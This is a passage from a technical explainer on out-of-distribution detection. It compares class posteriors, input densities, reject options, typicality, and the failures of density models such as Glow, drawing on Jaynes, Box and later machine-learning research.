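| 11 | 99.5% | 36.4% | 0.2% | 63.5% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 0.7% | 0.0002% | 99.3% |

Jaynes measures evidence in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. C starts at −60 decibels. Each of the first few defective widgets adds 7.73 decibels to C, while B is the main alternative, and each later one adds 4.73, after A has become the main alternative. A peaks at 10 decibels after seven widgets and then falls. Someone who had planned to accept A and stop testing once it reached 6 decibels would have stopped after the sixth widget and missed the fall.

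The prior of C corresponds to ε, and the probability of the data under C corresponds to u. After 11 defective widgets, A fits the data far better than B does, but the probability of the data under A is only 6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.90 under C. That difference is large enough to overcome C's prior of one in a million.

In a long series of tests, C overtakes A and B only if more than 79.4% of the widgets are defective, so it does not help when the data fit A and B poorly in some other way. Jaynes leaves as an exercise the case where the defective share settles near one quarter, which fits neither A nor B. A new hypothesis with a defect rate of exactly one quarter and a prior of one in a million would become the most probable only after about 700 widgets had been tested, because A and B predict such data nearly as well.

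Jaynes did not want a reasoning machine to become sceptical on its own, because it might then reject a true but startling fact. He preferred that the user supply hypotheses like C when there was reason to doubt the list.

### Checking a model without naming an alternative

That remedy requires someone to think of the broken machine in advance. The statistician George Box proposed a check that does not, in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), and set it out again in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982). Let y be the data, θ the unknown quantities and A the assumptions of the model. Box splits the model into two factors:

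$$p(y,\theta\mid A)=p(\theta\mid y,A)\;p(y\mid A).$$

Box's two factors, the posterior and the predictive density, correspond to the class posterior and the input density, with the class as θ and the input as y. Box uses the posterior for estimation, which takes the model's assumptions for granted. To criticise those assumptions, Box calculates how often the model would produce data with a predictive density as low as that of the actual data. Box writes that the posterior "can supply no information about the adequacy of the model".

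In one of Box's examples, an experimenter expects a success rate of about 0.2, with a prior weighted as heavily as 20 earlier trials, and then runs ten new trials. Three successes give a posterior with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Eight successes give a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.09. The two posteriors are about equally narrow, so their widths don't show that the second mean is far from both the expected rate and the observed rate of 0.8.

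The predictive check separates the two cases. Under the model, the probability of an outcome as improbable as eight successes is 0.0013, and for three successes it is 0.49. (Box prints 0.42, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) If the experimenter had been certain that the rate was 0.2, the posterior would have stayed at 0.2 whatever the data. Box's check would then have been the ordinary binomial significance test, which gives 0.00008 for eight successes.

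Box also considered the suggestion that models could be criticized using Bayes' rule alone, by comparing several of them. Suppose three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If a fourth model that nobody has thought of is a thousand times more probable than those three together, including it lowers the 0.998 to about 0.001. The ratios among the first three do not change, so they could not have revealed the problem. Box thought that studying how the data departed from the third model might well have revealed it, and might also have given clues to the fourth.

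The check requires p(y|A), which for a classifier is the input density, so someone who has only the softmax layer cannot run it. It also does not give the probability that the assumptions are false. A value of 0.0013 could still occur by chance under a correct model, and how plausible that is depends on the alternatives.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Unlike Jaynes's C, the hypothesis that something else is going on does not give a probability to every possible sequence of widgets. Philosophers of science call it the **catch-all hypothesis**. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* defines it as the hypothesis that all available theories are false, and cites a 1970 essay by the philosopher Abner Shimony.

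The catch-all is part of Bayes' rule whenever someone applies it to a single theory. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, writes the rule for a theory T in terms of T and its denial. For evidence E, it is

$$P(T\mid E)=\frac{P(T)\,P(E\mid T)}{P(T)\,P(E\mid T)+P(\neg T)\,P(E\mid\neg T)}.$$

The last term is the probability of the evidence if T is false, which averages over every rival theory, including those nobody has invented. An astronomer in 1860 would have needed general relativity to estimate well the probability of Mercury's observed orbit if Newton's theory of gravity was false.

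In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015), the statistician G.A. Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data, so probabilities of hypotheses cannot sum to 1. Savage replied that one can always complete the list with "something else", but admitted that the probability of the data under this entry would be "particularly vague". Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads, given "something else". Without an answer, the calculation cannot include the extra entry.

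Lindley said that he might give the unlisted hypotheses a probability of ε, but that his posterior was conditional on the true hypothesis being listed, and was correct under that condition. A softmax output is also conditional on the true class being listed. Barnard answered that ε could be anything up to 1, and that two probabilities of one third, each conditional on a different list, need not justify the same action. Lindley said he would bet at 2 to 1 in both cases. Barnard replied that this made sense only if Lindley knew the condition was true.

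Barnard's point applies directly to classifiers. A 99% probability of dog is conditional on the list of classes, so it means something different when the list has two animals than when it has a thousand objects, which may include the aeroplane.

Salmon avoids the problem by comparing theories only with each other. The catch-all cancels in the ratio of two posteriors, just as p(x) does for classes. Such ratios are enough to choose the best available theory, but not to tell whether any available theory is good. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) argues that very implausible alternatives are not always negligible, so a tiny prior may not justify ignoring the catch-all. In the formula for the unknown class, a small ε is negligible only if p(x) is much larger than εu(x), but a surprising input may have a p(x) far smaller than any reasonable ε.

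An upper bound can sometimes replace the missing likelihood. A sequence of widgets has a probability of at most 1 under any hypothesis, so after five defective widgets in Jaynes's example, a catch-all with a prior of one in a million has a posterior of at most 0.2%. Densities have no such upper bound. At x = 4 in the mixture with variance 4, an unknown class with ε = 0.01 and a sharp peak of height 100 at that point would have a posterior of 91%.

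Part of the catch-all may also become an ordinary hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors can then name as a possible cause of a patient's symptoms. Once they know how often the disease produces those symptoms, they can include it in their calculations like any other hypothesis.

### Two grounds for refusing to classify

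Engineers who build recognition systems have long had to decide when a machine should decline to give a label. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for the case where the list is complete. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and a refusal costs c. Choosing the most probable class has an expected cost of 1 minus its posterior, so the system should refuse when

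$$\max_k\,p(k\mid x)<1-c.$$

Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, explains that if the posteriors are exact, this rule rejects the fewest inputs for any given error rate. Dalitz also reports a finding by Fumera and colleagues that a separate threshold for each class can do better when the posteriors are estimated.

Chow's rule depends on the input only through the class posterior. With c = 0.1, it rejects inputs between −1.10 and 1.10 in all three mixtures with the posterior 1/(1+exp(−2x)). That is 7% of all inputs when the variance is 4, 52% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 0.25. But the rule accepts x = 4 in all three, however rare such an input is.

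In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson added a second ground for refusal, for problems where some classes are missing from the training data. They called Chow's rule ambiguity rejection and their own distance rejection. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, write the second rule as a threshold on the input density:

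$$p(x)<C_D.$$

With a threshold of 0.0001, this rule accepts x = 4 when the variance is 4 or 1 and rejects it when the variance is 0.25. Unlike Chow's rule, which does not account for the input density, this rule does not account for ambiguity between the classes, so it accepts x = 0 in all three mixtures even though the two classes are equally probable there.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the second kind novelty rejection, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) keeps the same division. In the survey, ambiguity also includes regions where the classifier is too simple to learn the true boundary, however much data it has. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a filter examining inputs before they reach the classifier can usually detect only novelty, because ambiguity depends on the classifier's output.

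Dalitz objects to handling novelty with an extra class called "unknown", for the same reason that Barnard objected to "something else". The distribution of such a class is itself unknown, and no training data can supply it. A density threshold seems to avoid the difficulty, since it requires neither ε nor u. Boatas and colleagues show that it contains both. If the unknown class is uniform over a region of volume V, then rejecting inputs with a density below C_D is the same as giving that class a prior of

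$$\varepsilon=\frac{C_D}{1/V+C_D}$$

and choosing it whenever it is more probable than all the known classes together. The threshold therefore fixes a combination of ε and u without anyone having to choose either.

Their application uses a threshold of 0.02. In a region of volume 1, this amounts to a prior of 2% for the unknown class, but in a region of volume 50 it amounts to 50%. The prior implied by a given threshold therefore depends on how widely the unknown inputs could be spread.

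Boatas and colleagues worked on a system to detect worn-out catalytic converters from oxygen sensors in a car. They had measurements from one fresh converter and one aged to the legal emission limit, but none from converters of intermediate age, because ageing them on a test bench was too expensive. They knew roughly where the measurements would lie for intermediate converters and for those beyond the limit, so they gave each group a uniform density over its own region. The system could then classify a converter with unfamiliar measurements as probably good or probably worse than the limit, depending on the region. It assigned a converter to one of the two measured types only if that type had a probability above 70%.

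They acknowledge that the uniform density misdescribes the missing converters, and that a suitable region is hard to choose when there are many measurements. They had not yet measured how often the system would raise false alarms.

Dalitz's application, reading old prints, shows why such systems need a second rule. The program may cut a broken symbol into fragments and classify each one. The class probabilities for a fragment sum to 1, even though the fragment is not a symbol. On two historic prints, Dalitz's method for detecting such cases worked well for broken and touching characters but was less reliable for specks and other noise.

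### Typicality probabilities

Forensic anthropologists have the same problem when they assign a skull to one of several reference groups, because the person may have belonged to none of them. Programs such as FORDISC therefore report both a posterior probability, which compares the reference groups with each other, and a **typicality probability**. A group's typicality probability is the share of its members that would be at least as far from the group's average as the skull is.

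With Gaussian groups, distance here means Mahalanobis distance. If the groups share a known covariance, the squared distance of a true member follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measurements. Suppose an analyst takes ten measurements of each of two skulls and compares them with two equally common groups:

| Squared distance to group 1 | Squared distance to group 2 | Posterior for group 1 | Typicality in group 1 |
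|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | 99.3% | 63% |
| 40 | 50 | 99.3% | 0.002% |

The posteriors are equal because they depend only on the difference between the squared distances, which is 10 for both skulls. About one in 60,000 members of group 1 would be as far from the group's average as the second skull, so the analyst has good reason to doubt that this skull belongs to either group.

Typicality checks an observation against a single group, much as Box's predictive check tests data against a whole model. Box mentions that the "atypicality indices" Aitchison and Aitken proposed for classification in 1976 use similar ideas. Typicality is easy to report because calculating it doesn't require ε or u, but it is not the probability that the skull belongs to the group. It also depends only on the features the analyst measured, so a skull from an unlisted population with similar dimensions would have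 a high typicality, like the 10 kg badger at the clinic.

### Training a class for everything else

A developer can collect examples of things that are not on the list and train the classifier with an extra class called "other". With enough data and a flexible network, the softmax output for "other" approaches the formula for the unknown class, with u set to the density of the collected examples and ε set to their share of the training set.

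Li and colleagues tested how well an added "other" class generalises. They trained a ResNet-18 on two classes of CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and used pictures of cups and skyscrapers for the "other" class. They then tested it on pictures from the remaining classes. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

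The formula helps explain the result. A picture of a hamster has a very low density among the keyboards and porcupines, and also among the cups and skyscrapers, so the training labels do not determine the ratio of the two densities. The network has to extrapolate, and features that separate a porcupine from a cup will tend to group a hamster with the porcupine.

Another method, called outlier exposure, uses similar examples without an extra class, by training the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for those examples. Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It improved detection on most of the test sets with new classes, but not on MNIST, whose digits look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and by more than 10% on altered images of the known classes. Training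 a network to spread its probability evenly for unusual images may also lower its confidence on unusual images of known classes, such as cats.

A developer who knows the density of the added examples can use an extra class to calculate the input density. Suppose the clinic mixes its records with an equal number of made-up weights, uniform between 0 and 100 kg, and trains a classifier to tell real from made-up. At 10 kg, a perfect classifier gives "made-up" a probability of 9.0%. The input density is then 0.01 × 91.0/9.0, or about 0.10 per kg, which matches the direct calculation. As before, knowing one class density is enough to determine the rest. He et al. trained their text classifier on a similar principle.

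Uniform noise would be a poor choice of added examples for photographs, because a network could separate it from real pictures almost perfectly and would learn little about which real pictures are common. The added examples have to be similar enough to real pictures that the two are difficult to tell apart.

Li and colleagues consider adding an "anything else" class the most natural way to make a classifier detect OOD inputs. They say the examples in this class must have something in common and represent what the classifier will encounter in use. They doubt that this is realistic for self-driving cars, which keep encountering new kinds of unfamiliar objects.

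## What a low density does and does not show

The class posterior leaves out the input density, and density thresholds catch some inputs that softmax confidence misses. But a low density does not define an unfamiliar input, even if we know the density exactly. Density depends on how people choose to record the input, and the inputs with the highest density may almost never occur.

### Density depends on the coordinates

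Suppose a feature x has a standard normal distribution. Its density is 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.00013 at x = 4, about 3,000 times lower. Now replace every x with its cumulative probability z, the share of draws that fall below x. The value 0 becomes 0.5 and the value 4 becomes 0.99997. Because z is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is 1 throughout that range. The recoding is reversible, so it loses no information, but no input has a low density any more.

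For an invertible recoding z = f(x) of one feature, the densities are related by

$$p_Z(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Density is probability per unit of width, and the recoding changes widths. Near x = 4, it shrinks a narrow range to about 0.00013 of its original width without changing its probability, so the density there rises. With several features, the denominator is the factor by which the recoding scales volumes. A nonlinear recoding can change how inputs rank by density, whereas switching from kilograms to grams keeps the ranking because it divides every density by the same number.

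A change of coordinates multiplies every class's density at an input by the same factor, so the factor cancels in Bayes' rule, just as an offset common to all the logits cancels in softmax. Two people who record the same inputs in different coordinates will therefore agree on every class posterior, even if they disagree about which inputs have a low density.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) propose in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly detector should flag the same objects under any continuous, invertible recoding. Density thresholds break this rule. If the density is positive everywhere, then for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a recoding that changes only one feature can make the density at every input equal that score. For the standard normal, one such recoding gives the point originally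 at x a density of 1 + x², which is 1 at x = 0 and 17 at x = 4.

Fixing the distribution in advance does not help if there are at least two features. Le Lan and Dinh show how to swap the densities of any two inputs without changing the overall distribution. They recode the data to be uniform, rotate a disc containing both points so that the points trade places, and then undo the recoding. The rotation fades to nothing at the edge of the disc. A network could therefore map photographs to a perfect standard Gaussian and still put an odd photograph where an ordinary one might have been.

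People rarely choose coordinates to mislead a detector, but cameras and image processing recode scenes in ways that nobody chose with anomalies in mind. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but they have the same density as the near-black ones because the near-black colours fill a thousand times as much of the colour space.

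Pixel values may be a sensible choice of coordinates, but that is an assumption about the inputs and has to be justified. Using the probability of a range instead of a density avoids part of the problem, because that probability is the same in any coordinates (x exceeds 4 about once in 31,600 draws). But someone still has to choose the range, and because the feature z is uniform, a range at the top of its scale is as probable as an equally wide one in the middle.

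The ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If p(x) is the density of the training inputs and u(x) the density of some alternative source, recoding the inputs divides both by the same factor and leaves p(x)/u(x) unchanged. The probability of an unknown class depends on that ratio, so it does not depend on the coordinates either. A plain density threshold corresponds to a uniform u, but inputs that are uniform in one set of coordinates are generally not uniform in another. Le Lan and Dinh favour ratios partly because people who use them must state their guess about the anomalies.

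### The densest point can be atypical

A standard Gaussian with 1,000 features has its highest density at the origin, and the log density at x is lower by half the squared distance from the origin. For a typical draw the difference is about 500 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the density at the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at the draw. Yet draws lie about 31.6 from the origin on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and about one in ten million falls within 28 of it.

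Doubling the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the region near the origin has too little volume to contain more than a tiny share of the probability, even though the density there is high.

The **typical set** consists of the inputs whose log density is close to its average. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) gives the condition for a Gaussian with d features, mean μ and variance σ² in every direction:

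$$\tfrac12\left|\,d-\frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

With 1,000 features and ε = 45, this set contains about 95% of draws. The left-hand side is 500 at the origin, so a typicality test rejects the origin, while a density threshold accepts it.

OOD detection can fail badly even when the density is exact. Suppose the training distribution is a Gaussian with variance 1, and the OOD inputs come from a Gaussian with the same mean but variance 0.8. The OOD inputs lie closer to the mean, so their log density under the training distribution is about 100 nats higher on average than that of the training inputs. Using that density as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.02%.

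Typicality also depends on an arbitrary choice of statistic, as Li and colleagues point out. The usual test for this Gaussian uses an input's distance from the centre, but one could equally use the average of its 1,000 features, which is also nearly constant across draws. The origin is perfectly typical by that measure. An input with every feature equal to 1 has a typical distance of 31.6, but its average is more than 31 standard deviations from zero. The typical set also depends on the coordinates because its definition uses the density. Recoding the inputs to a uniform distribution makes every input typical.

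### Higher densities for images from other datasets

Generative models of images can err in the same direction. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on several image datasets. A **normalizing flow** is an invertible network that turns images into Gaussian noise. The density it assigns to an image is the Gaussian density of the resulting noise times the factor by which the network scales volume near that image.

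Bits per dimension is minus the base-2 log density divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher densities. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on the house numbers of SVHN. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST also gave higher densities to MNIST digits (1.833 bits per dimension) than to clothing (2.958).

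Nalisnick and colleagues also found this result with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and with variational autoencoders, which generate images from a smaller set of hidden variables. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training. Images of a single colour had the highest densities. But a model trained on SVHN did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

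In the comparison by Grathwohl and colleagues, all the models were trained on CIFAR-10. JEM is the classifier trained to make its logits carry a density. The "steepness" rows use the length of the gradient of log density with respect to the pixels, with steeper inputs counted as OOD:

| Model and score | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, log density | 5% | 55% | 57% |
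| JEM, log density | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| Plain classifier, largest probability | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| JEM, largest probability | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Glow, steepness | 95% | 46% | 29% |
| JEM, steepness | 83% | 82% | 79% |

The plain classifier does better than both JEM's and Glow's density scores on SVHN and CIFAR-100, although its posterior is compatible with any input density. On faces, it does worse than JEM's density. Reversing Glow's score would raise its AUROC to 95% on SVHN but lower it below 50% on CIFAR-100 and faces.

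Grathwohl and colleagues proposed treating a steep density as a sign that an input lies outside the typical set, because they expected the density to change rapidly around an isolated peak. This test works fairly well for JEM. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, however, the gradient is zero at the origin, so the test gives a very atypical point the best possible score.

### True density or estimation error

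One explanation is that the models are roughly right and house numbers do have a high density under the distribution of CIFAR-10 images. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that a model's typical set may differ from its region of high density. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN's average pixel values are similar to CIFAR-10's but have less variance, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, much as the narrower Gaussian sits inside the wider one. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their densities.

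The variance argument predicts the result for a simplified version of Glow in which the stretching factor is the same for all images. It uses a second-order approximation and holds for any trained parameters. It therefore explains the model well but is weak evidence about the true density of photographs, because the prediction would be the same however well the model had learned that density.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes these failures to estimation error. Nobody would expect to draw an image of a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited draws. If the CIFAR-10 and house-number distributions have no possible images in common, the true CIFAR-10 density is zero at every house-number image, and a model that estimated this density perfectly would separate the two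 datasets perfectly.

Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the datasets are completely separate, because adding any amount of Gaussian noise to either makes its density positive everywhere. But that density can still be tiny. Slight noise would very rarely turn a picture of a horse into a house number, so the noise does not explain why the models give house numbers a higher density than horses.

A small error in probability is enough to produce the observed densities. For example, a model could draw from a good model of CIFAR-10 99% of the time and from a good model of SVHN 1% of the time. Ninety-nine of every hundred images it generated would look right, and its log density on each CIFAR-10 image would be at most 0.01 nats below that of the pure CIFAR-10 model, which would barely affect the training loss. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension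 on SVHN test images, and a weight of 1% adds only 6.6 bits per image. The mixture would therefore give SVHN images log densities about 4,300 bits higher than those of CIFAR-10 images, a larger gap than the one observed.

Models trained on artificial data, where the true density is known, make errors of this kind. In *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020), almost all samples from the true density fell in the typical set of each learned density, but only about 40% of samples from the learned densities fell in the true typical set. Maximum-likelihood training strongly penalises a model for giving too little density to the training data, but hardly at all for placing density elsewhere. The misplaced regions differed between models with different random starting points, which suggests using an ensemble. This finding does not fit well with the results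 for the five Glow models, which shared their errors on SVHN.

*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) points out that many different density models fit the same training data. Far from that data, a fitted density is an extrapolation, as a classifier's output is, and both are subject to epistemic uncertainty. For example, Glow and JEM were trained on the same images in the same kind of coordinates, but Glow usually assigns SVHN images a higher density than CIFAR-10 images (an AUROC of 5%), while JEM usually assigns them a lower one (67%). At least one of the two densities must therefore be badly wrong.

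The architecture may explain what the errors have in common. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and general ways of turning images into noise, neither of which is specific to the training images. The house-number images in SVHN have smooth backgrounds, so a model that has mainly learned to predict a pixel from its neighbours would predict their pixels well and assign them a high density. Estimation error therefore seems the better explanation for SVHN, though the Gaussian example shows that an exact density could also fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

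### Dividing by a background density

If the common properties of images dominate the density, one remedy is to estimate their contribution and divide it out. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) began with bacterial DNA, where a classifier will be given fragments from species that nobody had discovered when it was trained. They trained a generative model on ten known classes and tested it on classes discovered later. The log likelihood separated known from new classes with an AUROC of only 62.6%, partly because it depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which is a poor indicator of whether the species is new.

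Their method works as follows:

1. Train a generative model on the original data.
2. Make a corrupted copy of the data by replacing a random share of the letters or pixels, usually 10% to 20%.
3. Train a second model of the same design on the corrupted copy. The corruption destroys most of the specific patterns, so this model learns mainly the background statistics.
4. Score a new input by the log of the first model's likelihood divided by the second's.

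If the background and the specific content are independent, each likelihood is a product of two factors. The background factor cancels if both models have learned it equally well.

For the DNA fragments, the ratio raised the AUROC to 75.5%. The AUROC was 63.4% for the largest class probability of an ordinary classifier, 69.5% for an ensemble of 20 classifiers, and 52.5% for Mahalanobis distance. The gains on images were much larger. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC against MNIST rose from 8.9% to 99.4%, and for models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 9.5% to 93.0%. For Fashion-MNIST, the density had mostly varied with the number of black pixels, with a correlation of 0.85.

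Ren and colleagues tuned the amount of corruption on other OOD data, such as images of letters for the clothing experiment. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects to the extra training and tuning and instead corrects the likelihood for the complexity of each image.

No correction works for every kind of OOD input. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared these scores using variational autoencoders trained on Fashion-MNIST:

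| OOD images | Density alone | Background ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16.5% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 63.0% | 96.7% | 62.9% |
| SVHN | 99.8% | 54.6% | 99.9% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 100.0% | 99.1% | 50.8% |
| Noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.0% |

The background ratio fixes the failure on MNIST but makes SVHN detection almost random. The complexity correction works well on both datasets but fails on scenes and noise.

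Zhang and colleagues prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Under mild conditions, any score computed from a single input, even one that uses the exact density, fails to distinguish some OOD distribution from the training distribution. For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, OOD inputs could have the same distribution of distances from the origin as ordinary draws but all lie in one direction. Their log densities would then have the same distribution as those of ordinary draws, so the AUROC would be 50%, although anyone who saw a few of these inputs together would notice that they share a direction.

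The best possible score for detecting OOD inputs is the ratio p/q, where p is the true in-distribution density and q is the true OOD density. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests. Zhang and colleagues use it to show that a wrong density model can detect OOD inputs better than the right one. A model proportional to p/q, where one exists, ranks inputs better than p does whenever the two rankings differ.

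### Better density models and worse detection

Li and colleagues give a simple case, using the two Gaussians from the previous section, with variance 1 and means of 0 for the in-distribution data and 2 for the OOD data. A developer models the in-distribution data with a Gaussian of variance 1 and can choose its mean. A mean of 0 gives the true density, but the best mean for detection is minus infinity. The last column below shows what happens if the OOD inputs lie on the other side:

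| Mean of the model | AUROC, OOD mean of 2 | AUROC, OOD mean of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true density) | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| −1 | 91.9% | 50.0% |
| Far below 0 | 92.1% | 7.9% |

Moving the model's mean down makes it describe the data less accurately, but it gets better at ranking inputs from low to high, which is how the ratio of the two densities ranks them. This improvement comes entirely from knowing that OOD inputs are high, so without that knowledge the true density is the safer choice.

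This account also fits the earlier experiment in which Li and colleagues improved detection with ImageNet features by degrading the fitted mixture's covariance towards the identity matrix. They also trained flows of various sizes on CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the lowest likelihoods detected these images poorly, but beyond some point the AUROC fell as the likelihood rose.

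Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can fail in the same way. In 2025 Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, scoring images by its training loss, which approximates a bound on the log density. This score worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on textures. When they added noise to texture images, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on them. A model that has learned to remove noise from photographs in general will also have a low loss on many unfamiliar photographs.

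Generative models can still help find anomalies using a score other than density. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* compares scans with a model's reconstructions of them. This located the anomalies that had caused a separate liver-outlining program to fail. The comparison shows where a scan differs from what the model can reproduce, which a single density value for the whole scan cannot do.

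How unusual an input looks also depends on how finely the model divides its inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breeds would make every dog look unusual. A model of the two species would describe the data in less detail but be more useful for detecting other animals.

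### Three quantities for one patient

The 10 kg patient at the veterinary clinic shows how the class posterior, the input density and the density ratio differ. The alternative source in the last row is the badgers from the previous section, which average 10 kg with a standard deviation of 1 kg:

| Quantity | Question | In kilograms | In grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class posterior for dog | If this is a cat or a dog, how probable is a dog? | 98.9% | 98.9% |
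| Input density | How much probability do the clinic's cats and dogs have near this weight, per unit of weight? | 0.1008 per kg | 0.0001008 per g |
| Density ratio | How common is this weight among cats and dogs, relative to badgers? | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A ratio of 0.25 means a badger is four times as likely as a cat or dog from the clinic to weigh about 10 kg. The probability that this patient is a badger also depends on the share of badgers among all patients.
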